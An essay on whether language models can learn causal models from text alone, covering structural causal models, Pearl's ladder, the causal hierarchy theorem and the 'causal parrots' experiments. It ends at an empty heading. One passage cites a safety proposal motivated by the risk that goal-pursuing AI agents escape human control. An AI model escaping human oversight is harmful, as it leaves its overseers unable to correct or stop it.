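# Whether language models can learn causal models from text alone

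## Causal models, interventions and learning from text

A causal model describes which parts of a system affect which others, and how. People rely on one when they ask how a change would affect an outcome, such as what would happen to sales if a shop doubled its prices, or whether a patient would have lived on a different drug. A language model is a program that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of its training, it only predicts text and never acts on the world the text describes. Computer scientists disagree about whether such training can give a program a causal model good enough to predict the effects of a change. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "learning a causal model" can mean several things.

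### Equations, graphs and interventions

The usual mathematical form is the structural causal model (SCM): a set of variables with an equation for each, giving its value in terms of its causes and of chance. *Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level runs from 0 to 3, and the igniter is either pressed (1) or not (0). The equation for the flame is

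Flame = Gas level × Igniter

and a second equation makes the meat as well done as the flame is high, provided that someone has put it on the grill. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these run one way: the right-hand side fixes the left. An arrow from each variable on the right to the variable on the left turns the equations into a causal graph, the diagram of the SCM. The graph holds less than the equations do. It shows that the igniter affects the flame without showing how much.

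*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines an SCM as a set of background variables whose values come from outside the model, a probability distribution over them, the variables of interest, and a function for each variable of interest. All the randomness comes from the background variables. Once their values are set, the functions determine everything else. Statisticians have other ways of setting up causal questions, but *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) compares the three main frameworks and finds that they often lead to compatible conclusions.

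An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match. The meat comes out rare, but the gas knob stays where it was, because the effects of a change travel only forwards along the arrows. Someone who merely sees a low flame on a working grill can infer that the gas is low, but someone who has just lit the kerosene cannot.

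A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, the steak, which came out well done over a high flame, would have been rare if the flame had been low.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts questions into three levels, now widely known as the ladder of causation. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) calls them association, intervention and counterfactuals, and pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining. That customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss is an association, which a shop can find in its sales records. What would happen if the shop doubled its prices is a question about an intervention. Old sales records are not enough to answer it, even if prices have doubled before, because whatever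 caused the earlier rise may also have affected sales. Whether aspirin stopped a headache is a counterfactual question. According to Pearl, answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with some disease, half severe and half mild. Doctors favour the severe cases, treating 80% of them and 20% of the mild ones. Among mild cases, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without. Among severe cases, 50% recover with treatment and 40% without.

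| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones (0.58 against 0.72), but treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points for both severe and mild patients. If the hospital treated everyone, 250 severe and 450 mild patients would recover, a rate of 0.70. If it treated no one, the rate would be 0.60.

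Severity is a confounder here: a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. It affects who gets the treatment and it affects who recovers. In symbols, with z for severity, x for treatment and y for recovery, the two calculations are

seeing: P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

doing: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The two lines differ only in their weights. The rate among patients who actually got the treatment weights severe cases by 80%, their share of that group. The rate under a policy of treating everyone weights them by 50%, their share of all patients. The second line is the adjustment formula that Pearl derives for a graph of this shape.

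Without the severity column, only the bottom row of the table remains. A harmful drug that doctors assign by coin toss, with recovery rates of 0.58 on it and 0.72 off it, would produce the same row, and data on a million more patients would not help to tell the two cases apart. The hospital can record severity and apply the formula, but it must then assume that nothing else affects both treatment and recovery. As Pearl points out, data on these three variables cannot test that assumption. Alternatively, the hospital can run a randomised trial, in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug. This removes the arrow from severity to treatment, and the plain recovery rates are then 0.70 on the drug and 0.60 off it.

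These two routes start from different kinds of data. Observational data, such as the hospital's ordinary files, record a system in which nobody intervened. Interventional data, such as the results of the trial, record what happened when someone set a variable from outside.

Confounding can also make a treatment that is harmful overall look helpful. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors had mostly been giving it to people it helps, because they relied on a symptom that only resistant patients show.

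Even a perfect trial can't settle some questions at the third level of the ladder, such as whether a severely ill patient who went untreated and did not recover would have recovered with treatment. One SCM that fits all the figures gives each patient a single random number between 0 and 1, and a severe case recovers if the number is below 0.4 without treatment or below 0.5 with it. Since this patient did not recover, the number must have been at least 0.4, and one in six such patients would have recovered with treatment. Another SCM draws two independent numbers for each patient, one used with treatment and the other without. Under that model, the patient's chance of recovering with treatment would have been one in two. Both models imply the same observational data and the same results for every possible trial of the treatment, so only knowledge of the equations themselves could decide between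 them.

### Learning from a record

In pretraining, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over a vast body of text. No part of this process deals explicitly with causes, so if the model gains causal knowledge, it is because that knowledge helps to predict what people write.

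A language model learns passively, from a fixed record that it did not choose or produce. A passive learner can still learn from other people's interventions, so passive learning does not by itself confine a model to observational data, the lowest level of the ladder. A student who reads the report of the hospital's randomised trial, for example, learns passively from interventional data. An astronomer chooses where to point the telescope, so the learning is not passive, but the data are observational because nobody sets the brightness of a star. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point about the text that language models train on, which includes scientific articles and accounts of debugging that describe what people tried and what happened. "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational,"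 they write. How far such text gets a language model past Pearl's rule is a separate question, because a written account of an experiment differs from the experiment's data.

### What "text alone" leaves out

A model that learns from text alone has had no reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: the model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This lets the model act and see what happens. Pearl agreed in an interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), that reinforcement learning supplies data on interventions, and he placed it at "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder. "Text alone" also rules out tool use, such as running code or searching the web, and any experiment the model carries out while answering. It allows further training on written examples of good answers, because the model still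 only predicts text that it did not produce. It also allows prompts that contain data, such as the hospital's table, because the model only reads the data.

By this standard most of the leading models of 2026 are poor test subjects. They have gone through reinforcement learning, and many run code or call other tools as they answer. In 2023 Lampinen and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of a language model's learning happens in the passive phase, and that it was unclear whether the active training afterwards was needed to unlock causal abilities. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although more computing power in that first phase still helps. So when one of these models solves a causal problem, trial and error may have contributed. Failures are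 somewhat easier to interpret, because if a model with all this extra training gets a problem wrong, pretraining alone probably did not supply the skill either. Cleaner evidence comes from models that have had only pretraining, such as Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Lampinen and colleagues used, and from small models that researchers train from scratch on text they control.

Whether language models can learn causal models from text matters to people who want to build AI that predicts and explains but does not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI". Its world model would generate causal theories to explain observations, and its inference machine would use those theories to assign probabilities to answers to questions. Bengio and colleagues consider this safer because a system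 that only estimates probabilities has no goals to pursue, whereas AI agents that act on their own goals could escape human control. The system would need good causal knowledge without intervening in the world, so it would be easier to build if learning to predict text already yielded that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues doubt that it does in the form they want, since language models "do not separate knowledge into well-specified cause-effect relationships". They do expect such models to be good at suggesting hypotheses, because people write so much about causes.

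### Four meanings of "learning a causal model"

Someone who claims that a language model has learned a causal model of the hospital's drug might mean any of the following.

- It has stored stated causal facts. Somewhere in the training text is a sentence to the effect that the drug raises recovery rates, and the model can reproduce it in answer to a question.

- It can infer causal facts that the text does not state. Nobody has written about what the drug does to patients who also have kidney disease, and the model works it out from what people have written about the drug and about kidneys.

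- It can carry out causal calculations on a problem that it is given. The prompt contains the table for an invented drug, with the information that severity is the only common cause, and the model returns 0.70 and 0.60 where a careless reader would return 0.58 and 0.72.

- It holds an internal model that produces its answers. Something inside the network does the job of the variables and equations, so that if a researcher altered the part that stands for severity, the model's answers about recovery would shift as the SCM implies.

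A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A program that looked up sentences in a medical encyclopedia would have only the stored facts, and a short script that applies the adjustment formula can do the calculation without any medical information. Much of the argument over language models is between people who have different abilities in mind. In the interview with Mackenzie, Pearl granted that text may contain information from the upper levels of the ladder but denied that ChatGPT has a causal model. These claims are consistent, because the first is about stored facts and the second is about an internal model. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models only recite causal knowledge. They too accept that the models have stored facts, but dispute the other abilities. Their example is the effect of altitude on temperature, which a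 program could work out from measurements taken in cities and on mountains, or pick up from Wikipedia.

Each meaning needs a different test. To test for stored facts, it is enough to ask the language model questions. To show inference, an experimenter has to establish that the answer was missing from the training text, which is hard when that text is a large part of the internet. Tests of calculation need invented variables, so that the language model can't rely on memorized answers. A claim about an internal model needs evidence from inside the network, because two programs can produce identical answers in different ways.

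## Whether text escapes the limits on observational data

One argument holds that a system that learns only by predicting its data can never work out the effects of an intervention, however much data it has. If it is right, most of these tests are pointless. The argument depends on Pearl's rule that answering a question on one level of his ladder of causation requires information from that level or a higher one. Mathematicians have since proved a version of that rule, but it doesn't apply neatly to text.

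### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues, who proved the theorem, say that a higher level of the ladder "collapses" to a lower one if every SCM that has the same observable variables as the true SCM and matches it on all lower-level facts also matches it on all higher-level facts. If intervention collapsed to association, someone with perfect observational data could pick any SCM that fitted the data and calculate the right effects of interventions from it, even if it was the wrong SCM.

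The causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse. The SCMs for which any level collapses form a set of measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Intervention never collapses to association, because for every SCM there is another that implies the same observations but different results for some intervention. Counterfactuals occasionally collapse to interventions, when chance plays no part between cause and effect. For example, if a coin toss sets a switch and a lamp always copies the switch, experiments on the switch are enough to establish that the lamp would have been off if the switch had been off.

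The theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the lower level, so neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power would help.

One of the examples that Bareinboim and colleagues give has only two observable variables, a treatment X and recovery Y. Two fair coins, C₁ and C₂, supply all the randomness, and each lands 0 or 1 for each patient. In what might be called the no-effect model, one coin decides who gets the treatment and the other decides who recovers:

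X = C₁, Y = C₂

In the hidden-benefit model, patients get the treatment if their two coins match. They recover if C₁ is 1, or if C₂ is 1 and they get the treatment.

| C₁ | C₂ | Treated | Recovered | Would recover if treated | Would recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

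In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. An analyst with these data would probably conclude that the treatment does nothing. That is correct in the no-effect model, where treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at one half. In the hidden-benefit model, treating everyone would raise it to three quarters. The data don't show this benefit because the treatment would help only patients whose coins land 0 and 1, and they never receive it.

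The coins in the hidden-benefit model are confounders, but two SCMs can produce the same observations and different results under intervention even without confounding. Bareinboim and colleagues also compare a chain X → Z → Y with its reverse, Y → Z → X. If each variable copies its cause nine times out of ten, the two chains produce identical observations. But setting X to 1 raises the probability that Y is 1 to 0.82 in the chain that starts with X, and leaves it at 0.5 in the chain that ends with X.

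Causal inference from observational data is still possible, but it needs assumptions. The hospital could use the adjustment formula because it assumed a causal graph. Ibeling and Icard (2021) point out in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that observational data are enough to recover a whole SCM if its equations are linear, its random variation does not follow a bell curve and there are no hidden common causes. But they also prove that assumptions strong enough to support causal inferences cannot be verified statistically, even in principle. Knowing the order of events would show which of the two chains is right, but it would not distinguish the coin models, because treatment comes before recovery in both. Ibeling and Icard show that knowing the order does not generally make experimental data enough to answer counterfactual questions either.

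### Pearl's argument against learning by prediction

In 2018, before the proof, Pearl applied the rule to machine learning in general. He argued that a system that optimises a property of its data "while making no reference to the world outside the data" stays on the level of association, however sophisticated the score its training improves. It could not answer a question about an intervention it had never encountered, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes, but a child learns the effects of interventions by playing with things. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl described the achievements of deep learning, the use of large neural networks, as "curve fitting". He was impressed that curve fitting could solve so many problems, but held that associations are not enough to answer questions about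 interventions, and that "this is a mathematical fact, not opinion".

The argument, applied to a language model, is that a system that learns to predict can at best learn the probabilities in its data, and that these describe associations, which don't determine the effects of interventions. The argument holds only if the probabilities and the interventions concern the same variables. They did for most of the systems Pearl had in mind. His example in the interview was a program that labels pictures as "cat" or "tiger", and such pictures don't come with reports of what happened when somebody changed something.

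### A trial report in the training text

If a language model trains only on the hospital's case notes, and those notes never mention severity, it cannot tell the hospital's helpful drug from a harmful one that doctors assign by coin toss.

The training text could also include this sentence: "In a randomised trial, 70% of patients on the drug recovered, compared with 60% of those on a placebo." If the drug were the harmful one, the figures would have been 58% and 72%. The two situations would then produce different texts even though their notes are identical, so a system that only predicts words could learn the difference.

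This does not contradict the theorem, which limits what observations of some variables can reveal about interventions on those same variables. A language model observes words rather than treatments and recoveries. It still learns only associations among those words, such as the conditional probability that "70%" comes next given the start of the sentence. But the number in the sentence is P(y | do(x)), because researchers intervened and wrote down what happened. (Zečević and colleagues call an arrangement of this kind a meta SCM.) The theorem does limit what a model can learn about interventions on the text itself. For example, a model can't learn from the hospital's notes what its doctors would have written if the manufacturer had paid them to praise the drug.

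Text can also state assumptions. A reader who learns from it that severity is the only confounder, and who has the full table, can use the adjustment formula without needing a trial. An account of how the drug works in the body could even supply part of the equations that counterfactuals require. However, text is less reliable on counterfactuals than on interventions. The trial report records what people saw, but a sentence such as "she would have lived if they had treated her" is a judgement, since nobody saw her treated, and its accuracy depends on the writer's own causal model.

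Even with the trial report, a reader has to assume that the word "randomised" describes what the researchers did, because a fraudulent researcher could have written the same sentence. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an old adage, "no causes-in, no causes-out". It also applies to language models, whose causes were put in by people who ran experiments and wrote about them.

### What Pearl conceded in 2023

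Pearl accepted much of this in the 2023 interview with Mackenzie. He said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof, because he had not allowed for training text that contained causal information. A program could cite such information "without experiencing any of the underlying data". He even said that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text". This is slightly imprecise, because the restrictions still hold, but a model that reads about experiments has more than level-one information.

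Pearl's example was a firing squad. A captain signals, two soldiers fire, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. The question is whether the prisoner would be alive if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first replied that shooting people is dangerous. With more prompting, it said that the second soldier could still have killed the prisoner. It finally answered that the prisoner would still be dead because the second soldier would have fired on the same signal, and Pearl graded this answer A+. The answer is weak evidence of causal reasoning because the example comes from *The Book of Why*, which Pearl and Mackenzie published in 2018, and ChatGPT may have trained on discussions of it. The answer also began "Given the additional information", which suggests that the prompts had by then spelled out the rules.

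Pearl still maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model, meaning a structure in which it could place new knowledge. "It won't generalize," he said, so users would have to prompt it again from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure. He thinks people, by contrast, are born with a causal model, or a template for one, and update it as they learn. He described no test of his claim about generalisation in the interview, but if he is right, a model that solves the firing squad problem should do much worse when the same causal structure appears in an unfamiliar story.

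Pearl has remained sceptical as language models have improved. In a January 2026 interview for Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he again tied their limits to the ladder of causation and argued that more data and computing power would not remove them. According to a social media post quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026), he also argues that the models never receive hospitals' raw data on treatments, only what doctors have written about them, and that those doctors already have a mental model of disease and treatment.

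In 2018 he objected that the information was missing, but now he objects that it is second-hand. Much medical writing is second-hand in this way, but a trial report normally gives the two recovery rates themselves, which are all a reader needs to work out the drug's average effect.

### Tiehen's "mini-Lovelace" reply

Pearl has proposed a "mini-Turing test" in which a machine is told a simple story and must answer questions about what caused what as well as a three-year-old would. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen expects language models to pass eventually. He reads Pearl's case against them as an argument from underdetermination. On this reading, facts on a lower level don't determine facts on a higher level, so a system with only lower-level data would need something more, such as innate knowledge.

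Tiehen answers that even if causes are unobservable, the word "cause" is as easy to find in a text as the word "red". A system can therefore learn how likely a text that describes a firing squad is to contain a particular counterfactual statement. That is a conditional probability, P(y | x), so the system can use it to answer counterfactual questions without leaving the level of association.

Tiehen takes this as a reason to distrust the test. His "mini-Lovelace" reply alludes to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". The kind of system Tiehen describes depends entirely on people who can act and imagine to put what they find into words. It could pass the test without understanding interventions or counterfactuals.

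The system does depend on others for its causal knowledge, but that does not determine what it can do with that knowledge. Someone who has learned all their chemistry from a textbook may still be able to predict the result of a reaction that the book never mentions. Tiehen's reply is convincing against a system that has only learned which sentences tend to follow familiar kinds of story, but much less convincing against one that has extracted from many such stories a general method for working out what would have happened. Either system could answer correctly about a story involving a firing squad. Tiehen shows that no theorem prevents a model from giving the right answers, but this leaves open which kind of system training produces.

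### Whether varied text works like an experiment

In the arguments so far, a language model at most reads about other people's experiments. In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher of science Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) makes the bolder claim that training on text is itself a variant of the experimental method. He calls this variant "variational induction", and its main tool is the method of difference. For example, a person in an unfamiliar room can learn which switch controls which light by flipping one switch at a time and watching which lights change. Pietsch compares the switches to the tokens a model has read so far and the light to the next token.

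One of Pietsch's examples is the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'". Replacing "German" with "French" changes the last word to "chien", and replacing "dog" with "cat" changes it to "Katze". Replacing "word" with "token" doesn't affect the last word. A model that ignores "German" will get some of these sentences wrong, so training pushes it to find the words that make a difference. Pietsch adds that developers look for text that is as varied as possible and usually delete duplicates, which would be odd if the models learned mainly from repetition.

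This is a plausible account of how a model learns which words matter for predicting the next word, but learning what matters in the world takes more. The method of difference works only if the cases being compared are alike in every relevant respect except the one being examined. Pietsch calls this the homogeneity condition. The person with the light switches meets it by leaving the other switches alone. In a body of text, several circumstances may change together from one sentence to the next.

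The hospital's notes, again without severity, are an example. Replacing "treated" with "untreated" raises the chance that the next word is "recovered" from 0.58 to 0.72. The word makes a difference, and a well-trained model will learn exactly that difference, as Pietsch's own mathematics implies. Suppose that a certain token follows a certain context in a fraction y of N cases, and that the model gives it probability x. The loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, is then

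−N y ln x − N (1 − y) ln(1 − x)

and it is lowest when x = y. The best possible model of the notes therefore gives a treated patient a 58% chance of recovery. This is the right answer to a question about seeing, but not to one about doing. If the notes did record severity, the model would compare patients who were equally ill and learn that the drug helps. So variation in the notes reveals the drug's effect only if they record every confounder, the same assumption that the adjustment formula needs.

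Pietsch argues that training removes misleading correlations. In his example, rain makes a street wet, and people in raincoats are present 95% of the time when the street is wet. A model that relies on the raincoats will make mistakes that a model relying on the rain avoids, so training should teach it to ignore the raincoats. But this assumes that the text mentions the rain. If it mentioned only the raincoats, they would be the best predictor available, and the model would be right to use them. Prediction also doesn't show which event is the cause and which is the effect. After "The street was wet because it had", a good guess is "rained", so the model predicts the cause from the effect. The direction comes from the word "because", which a person had to write.

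Text from varied sources helps expose the problem. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients but gives the drug to 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones. Its notes would show that 82% of treated patients recovered, compared with 48% of untreated ones. A model that read both hospitals' notes would have evidence that something besides the drug affected recovery. But it could not work out the drug's effect, because the same notes would result if both hospitals assigned the drug by coin toss and it harmed patients in one town and helped those in the other.

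Pietsch accepts that training text may not vary enough, and he claims that the causal structure in text matches the world only "if the training corpora are adequately chosen". Text best meets this condition when it describes cases where somebody changed one thing and kept the rest the same, such as a report of a trial or a programmer's account of editing one line of code and rerunning the program. The writer has then already applied the method of difference to the world. Pietsch's account may well describe how a model absorbs such results, but it does not show that varied text can replace the experiments.

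### What people learn from books

People also get much of their causal knowledge second-hand. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never studied the matter themselves. In the interview with Mackenzie, Pearl similarly likened learning from text to having teachers who cannot experiment, and who learned from other teachers who had learned from books. "You can learn a lot of causal information from books," he said.

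The comparison shows that people can learn particular facts about interventions from text, but it is less helpful on whether they can learn the general idea of an intervention that way. People spend years pushing, dropping and breaking things before they learn to read. Bareinboim and colleagues cite research in developmental psychology in which children form causal hypotheses and test them by intervening. A reader of the trial report therefore already knows what it is like to change one thing and watch what happens to another. The human case can't settle whether text alone is enough, because no human has ever learned about cause and effect purely from text, and people may rely on experience that they could in principle do without.

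Pearl's inborn template, if it exists, might supply some of the assumptions that causal inference requires and that data can't verify, such as that an effect never comes before its cause. But people have also written such assumptions down in physics and statistics textbooks, which language models train on. It is uncertain whether a system that began without the template could learn to apply these assumptions and not just quote them. Pearl compares machine learning to natural selection, which presumably produced the template, but natural selection is a weak precedent for learning from text because it worked on animals that acted and then survived or died depending on the results.

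### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out inferring the effects of interventions from purely observational data without causal assumptions. If everything written about a drug were case notes like the hospital's, neither a language model nor a human reader could learn from them whether the drug works. One report of a good trial might change that. Pearl's claim that scale cannot overcome the limits of the ladder is therefore right about text that contains only observations, but it does not apply to a larger collection of text that also describes more experiments.

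The theorem is about which facts determine which others. It involves no learner or training method, so it doesn't show how well a language model uses those descriptions. Suppose the trial report also gives recovery rates on the drug of 50% for severe cases and 90% for mild ones. One model might learn only to reproduce those figures when a prompt resembles the report. Another might be able to work out the overall recovery rate if a hospital where 90% of patients are mild cases gave everyone the drug. The answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, which isn't in the report. Both models could predict the report equally well, so it would take a question like this one to tell them apart.

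## The argument that language models only repeat causal statements

A model that has read the hospital's trial report may only be able to repeat its figures. Zečević and colleagues believe that when language models answer causal questions correctly, it is only because their training text stated the answers. They call such models "causal parrots", a play on "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues applied to language models in 2021.

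### Measurements and an encyclopedia

The argument starts from the effect of altitude on temperature, which a program could learn from measurements or from a Wikipedia article. The structural causal model (SCM) is T = f(A, U), where T is temperature, A is altitude and U is everything else that affects temperature. If the equation is linear and a few other assumptions hold, a program can work out from measurements alone that altitude is the cause. But language models are trained on text that already states the answer. Meta trained its language model OPT, for example, on a collection that included more than six gigabytes of Wikipedia.

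The measurements and the article both exist because altitude affects temperature. But Zečević and colleagues suggest that learning from measurements is what people mean by "understanding", and that someone who has only read the article merely knows the fact. They add that sentences can be false, so a model that gets its causal knowledge from them will pick up falsehoods too. This would explain why language models get some causal questions right and others wrong.

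### Chocolate and Nobel prizes

The variables of an SCM are usually things like altitude, but a variable's value can also be a causal graph or a sentence about one. Zečević and colleagues call one SCM "meta" with respect to another if ordinary observations of the first can answer questions about interventions in the second. For example, the researchers who ran and reported the hospital's trial are part of a meta SCM. An earlier workshop paper, *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2022), described this as a possible "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem.

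Their worked example comes from a 2012 article by Franz Messerli, which reported that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (the correlation was 0.791). The likely explanation is that wealth raises both. In a simplified version, three fair coins, Z, E₁ and E₂, each land 0 or 1 for every country. Z stands for wealth, X = 1 means high chocolate consumption, and Y = 1 means many laureates:

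X = Z × E₁, Y = Z × E₂

A quarter of all countries have many laureates. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, the share is one half, because all of them are wealthy. If someone makes a country eat a lot of chocolate, the equation for Y doesn't change, so the probability of many laureates is still 1/4.

The meta SCM for this example has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph X ← Z → Y. A grid can represent it, with a 1 for each arrow:

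| From | to X | to Y | to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who observes W can see that no arrow leads from X to Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1) = 1/4.

However, W alone doesn't supply the number, because the graph would look the same if the coins were biased. Zečević and colleagues take P(Y = 1) = 1/4 from the original SCM and combine it with the graph. So their illustration includes a small inference, and a parrot could give the result only if somebody had already written it down.

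### The conjecture

The paper's central claim, a conjecture called "correlation of causal facts", is that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and stating it is the best response by the measure that training optimises. Statements that altitude makes places colder and questions about whether it does tend to occur together in text, since the same physical reality lies behind both. A language model that learns this correlation will answer correctly without any model of the atmosphere.

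Zečević and colleagues also give a formula:

f(Q) = A ⟺ f(Q) minimizes training error

Here Q stands for causal questions about some system, A for the answers that observations of the meta SCM provide, and f for the language model's predictions. The formula does not match the words very well. It doesn't require the answer to have appeared in the training text, so a model that worked out the answer would also satisfy it, if doing so gave the lowest error. It also implies that the answer with the lowest training error is always right, which is false if most of the text repeats a myth, because the myth is then the best prediction. The version in words is the one worth testing, because it is the one that would make language models parrots.

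According to Zečević and colleagues, a proof would have to do three things:

- identify the meta SCM that produced the causal facts in the training data;
- show that those facts are the best answers to the questions, as measured by training error;
- show that language models do give those facts as answers.

They consider the first two infeasible "or at least fiendishly difficult", and their experiments address only the last. Willig and colleagues had explained that looking for the correlations directly would require the training data and about as much computing power as training the model. But right answers from models can't establish the conjecture, because a model that reasons would also give them.

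### The experiments

Zečević and colleagues first tested OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT and Aleph Alpha's Luminous, and later added GPT-4. These models are now mainly of historical interest. The percentages below show how many answers were correct. "Examples" means that the prompt began with up to eight solved problems of the same kind, and the figure is for the number of examples that worked best.

| | Letter chains | Letter chains, examples | Word chains | Word chains, examples | Physics |
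|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 45 | 100 | 33 | 73 | 61 |
| Luminous | 50 | 75 | 47 | 60 | 11 |
| OPT | 20 | 80 | 27 | 67 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | not needed | 87 | 100 | 92 |

The 20 letter-chain questions resemble "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" The chains have up to ten letters, and some questions ask about only part of the chain or list its links out of order. The three older models often failed in ways that had little to do with causation. When told that A causes B and asked whether A causes B, GPT-3 replied that there was not enough information, and OPT usually just repeated the questions it was given.

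Solved examples raised scores a great deal, but some of the gain was illusory. Answering "yes" every time would score 75%, exactly Luminous's score. OPT got 16 questions right with four examples but 6 with five. The fifth example's answer was "no", and answering "no" every time would have gotten 5 right. GPT-3's results are harder to dismiss, because it got at least 17 right with any number of examples from one to eight. Zečević and colleagues object that the examples lay out the reasoning, so the model may only be copying it. It may be, but the examples used different letters from the questions, and applying a procedure to new material is more than repeating a causal statement.

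The physics questions described simple scenes, such as a ball on a tilted board above a bucket, and the researchers accepted any plausible answer. One group of questions was about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, and GPT-3 answered that it is. When the prompt described this answer as what "most people say" and ended with "but in reality", GPT-3 completed the sentence correctly, although the new wording added no facts about weight.

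Another experiment tested recall more directly. The researchers took six systems with a published causal graph, including one for cancer and one for earthquakes, and asked about every pair of variables in both directions and in five wordings. They counted how many arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the model's graph. In the earthquake graph, a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm, and the alarm prompts John and Mary to call. GPT-3's version needed 4.6 corrections on average, whereas a graph with no arrows would have needed four, one for each arrow in the true graph.

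Zečević and colleagues judged GPT-4 to be "as bad" as GPT-3 on this part of the evaluation. Their count of corrections supports that judgment, at 7.4 for GPT-4 and 7.0 for GPT-3 on the cancer graph. But GPT-3's count was low partly because it drew few arrows. GPT-4 had the higher F₁ score, which penalises both missed and false arrows, on all five graphs where they scored both models. On a graph about driving, it scored 0.64 against GPT-3's 0.11. They did not score GPT-4 on the earthquake graph, because it sensibly answered that it knew nothing about John or Mary.

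The models' answers depended too much on wording. GPT-3's graphs changed markedly with the phrasing of the question, and Luminous's graph about health had fewer arrows when "fitness" replaced "mobility". However, the models were more likely to give a single direction when the question was "Does X cause Y?" than when it was "Are X and Y causally related?" Zečević and colleagues thought this might mean that the models had learned the difference between the two questions.

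For comparison, the researchers built a system that only looks things up. They took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, and wrote each one out in both the correct and the reversed direction. The system answered a question by finding the most similar sentence, as measured by a GPT-3 model. It got the link from smoking to cancer right in all five wordings because ConceptNet contains that pair. The system was unreliable where the researchers could not confirm that the database held a relevant fact. It also had trouble with direction. For example, it matched one question about whether driving style affects fuel to the reversed sentence "lack of fuel causes driving" and so gave the wrong answer.

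Zečević and colleagues count all these results as evidence for their conjecture. They admit that the models answered wrongly "way too often" and call them weak parrots. The conjecture is very hard to refute on these terms, because no score on these tests could count against it if right answers count as reciting and wrong answers as reciting badly.

### GPT-4 and contamination

GPT-4's results on letter chains and physics seem to count against the conjecture. Zečević and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on their questions. The workshop paper was online by then, and they had sent the questions to earlier models through OpenAI's service, whose terms allowed the company to use them. They call this explanation speculative and say they can't prove it.

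The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The workshop paper also used the six causal graphs, and the researchers saw no such leap on those, although the paper showed them as pictures, which would have been harder to learn from. More importantly, the researchers did not mark the word chains as possibly contaminated. These 15 questions are letter chains with words in place of the letters. Some are about rising temperatures, melting poles and rising seas, and six are about made-up things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Without any solved examples, GPT-4 got all six of the made-up ones right. Its two mistakes came on questions that included real things, and the researchers attribute them to outside assumptions the model made. A model that only repeated causal statements should do worst on the made-up words, because no text has ever stated what a Quab causes.

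The conjecture is about language models in general, so GPT-4's success on the six yes-or-no questions counts against it. But six questions are few, and OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what text alone can teach.

### A weak claim and a strong one

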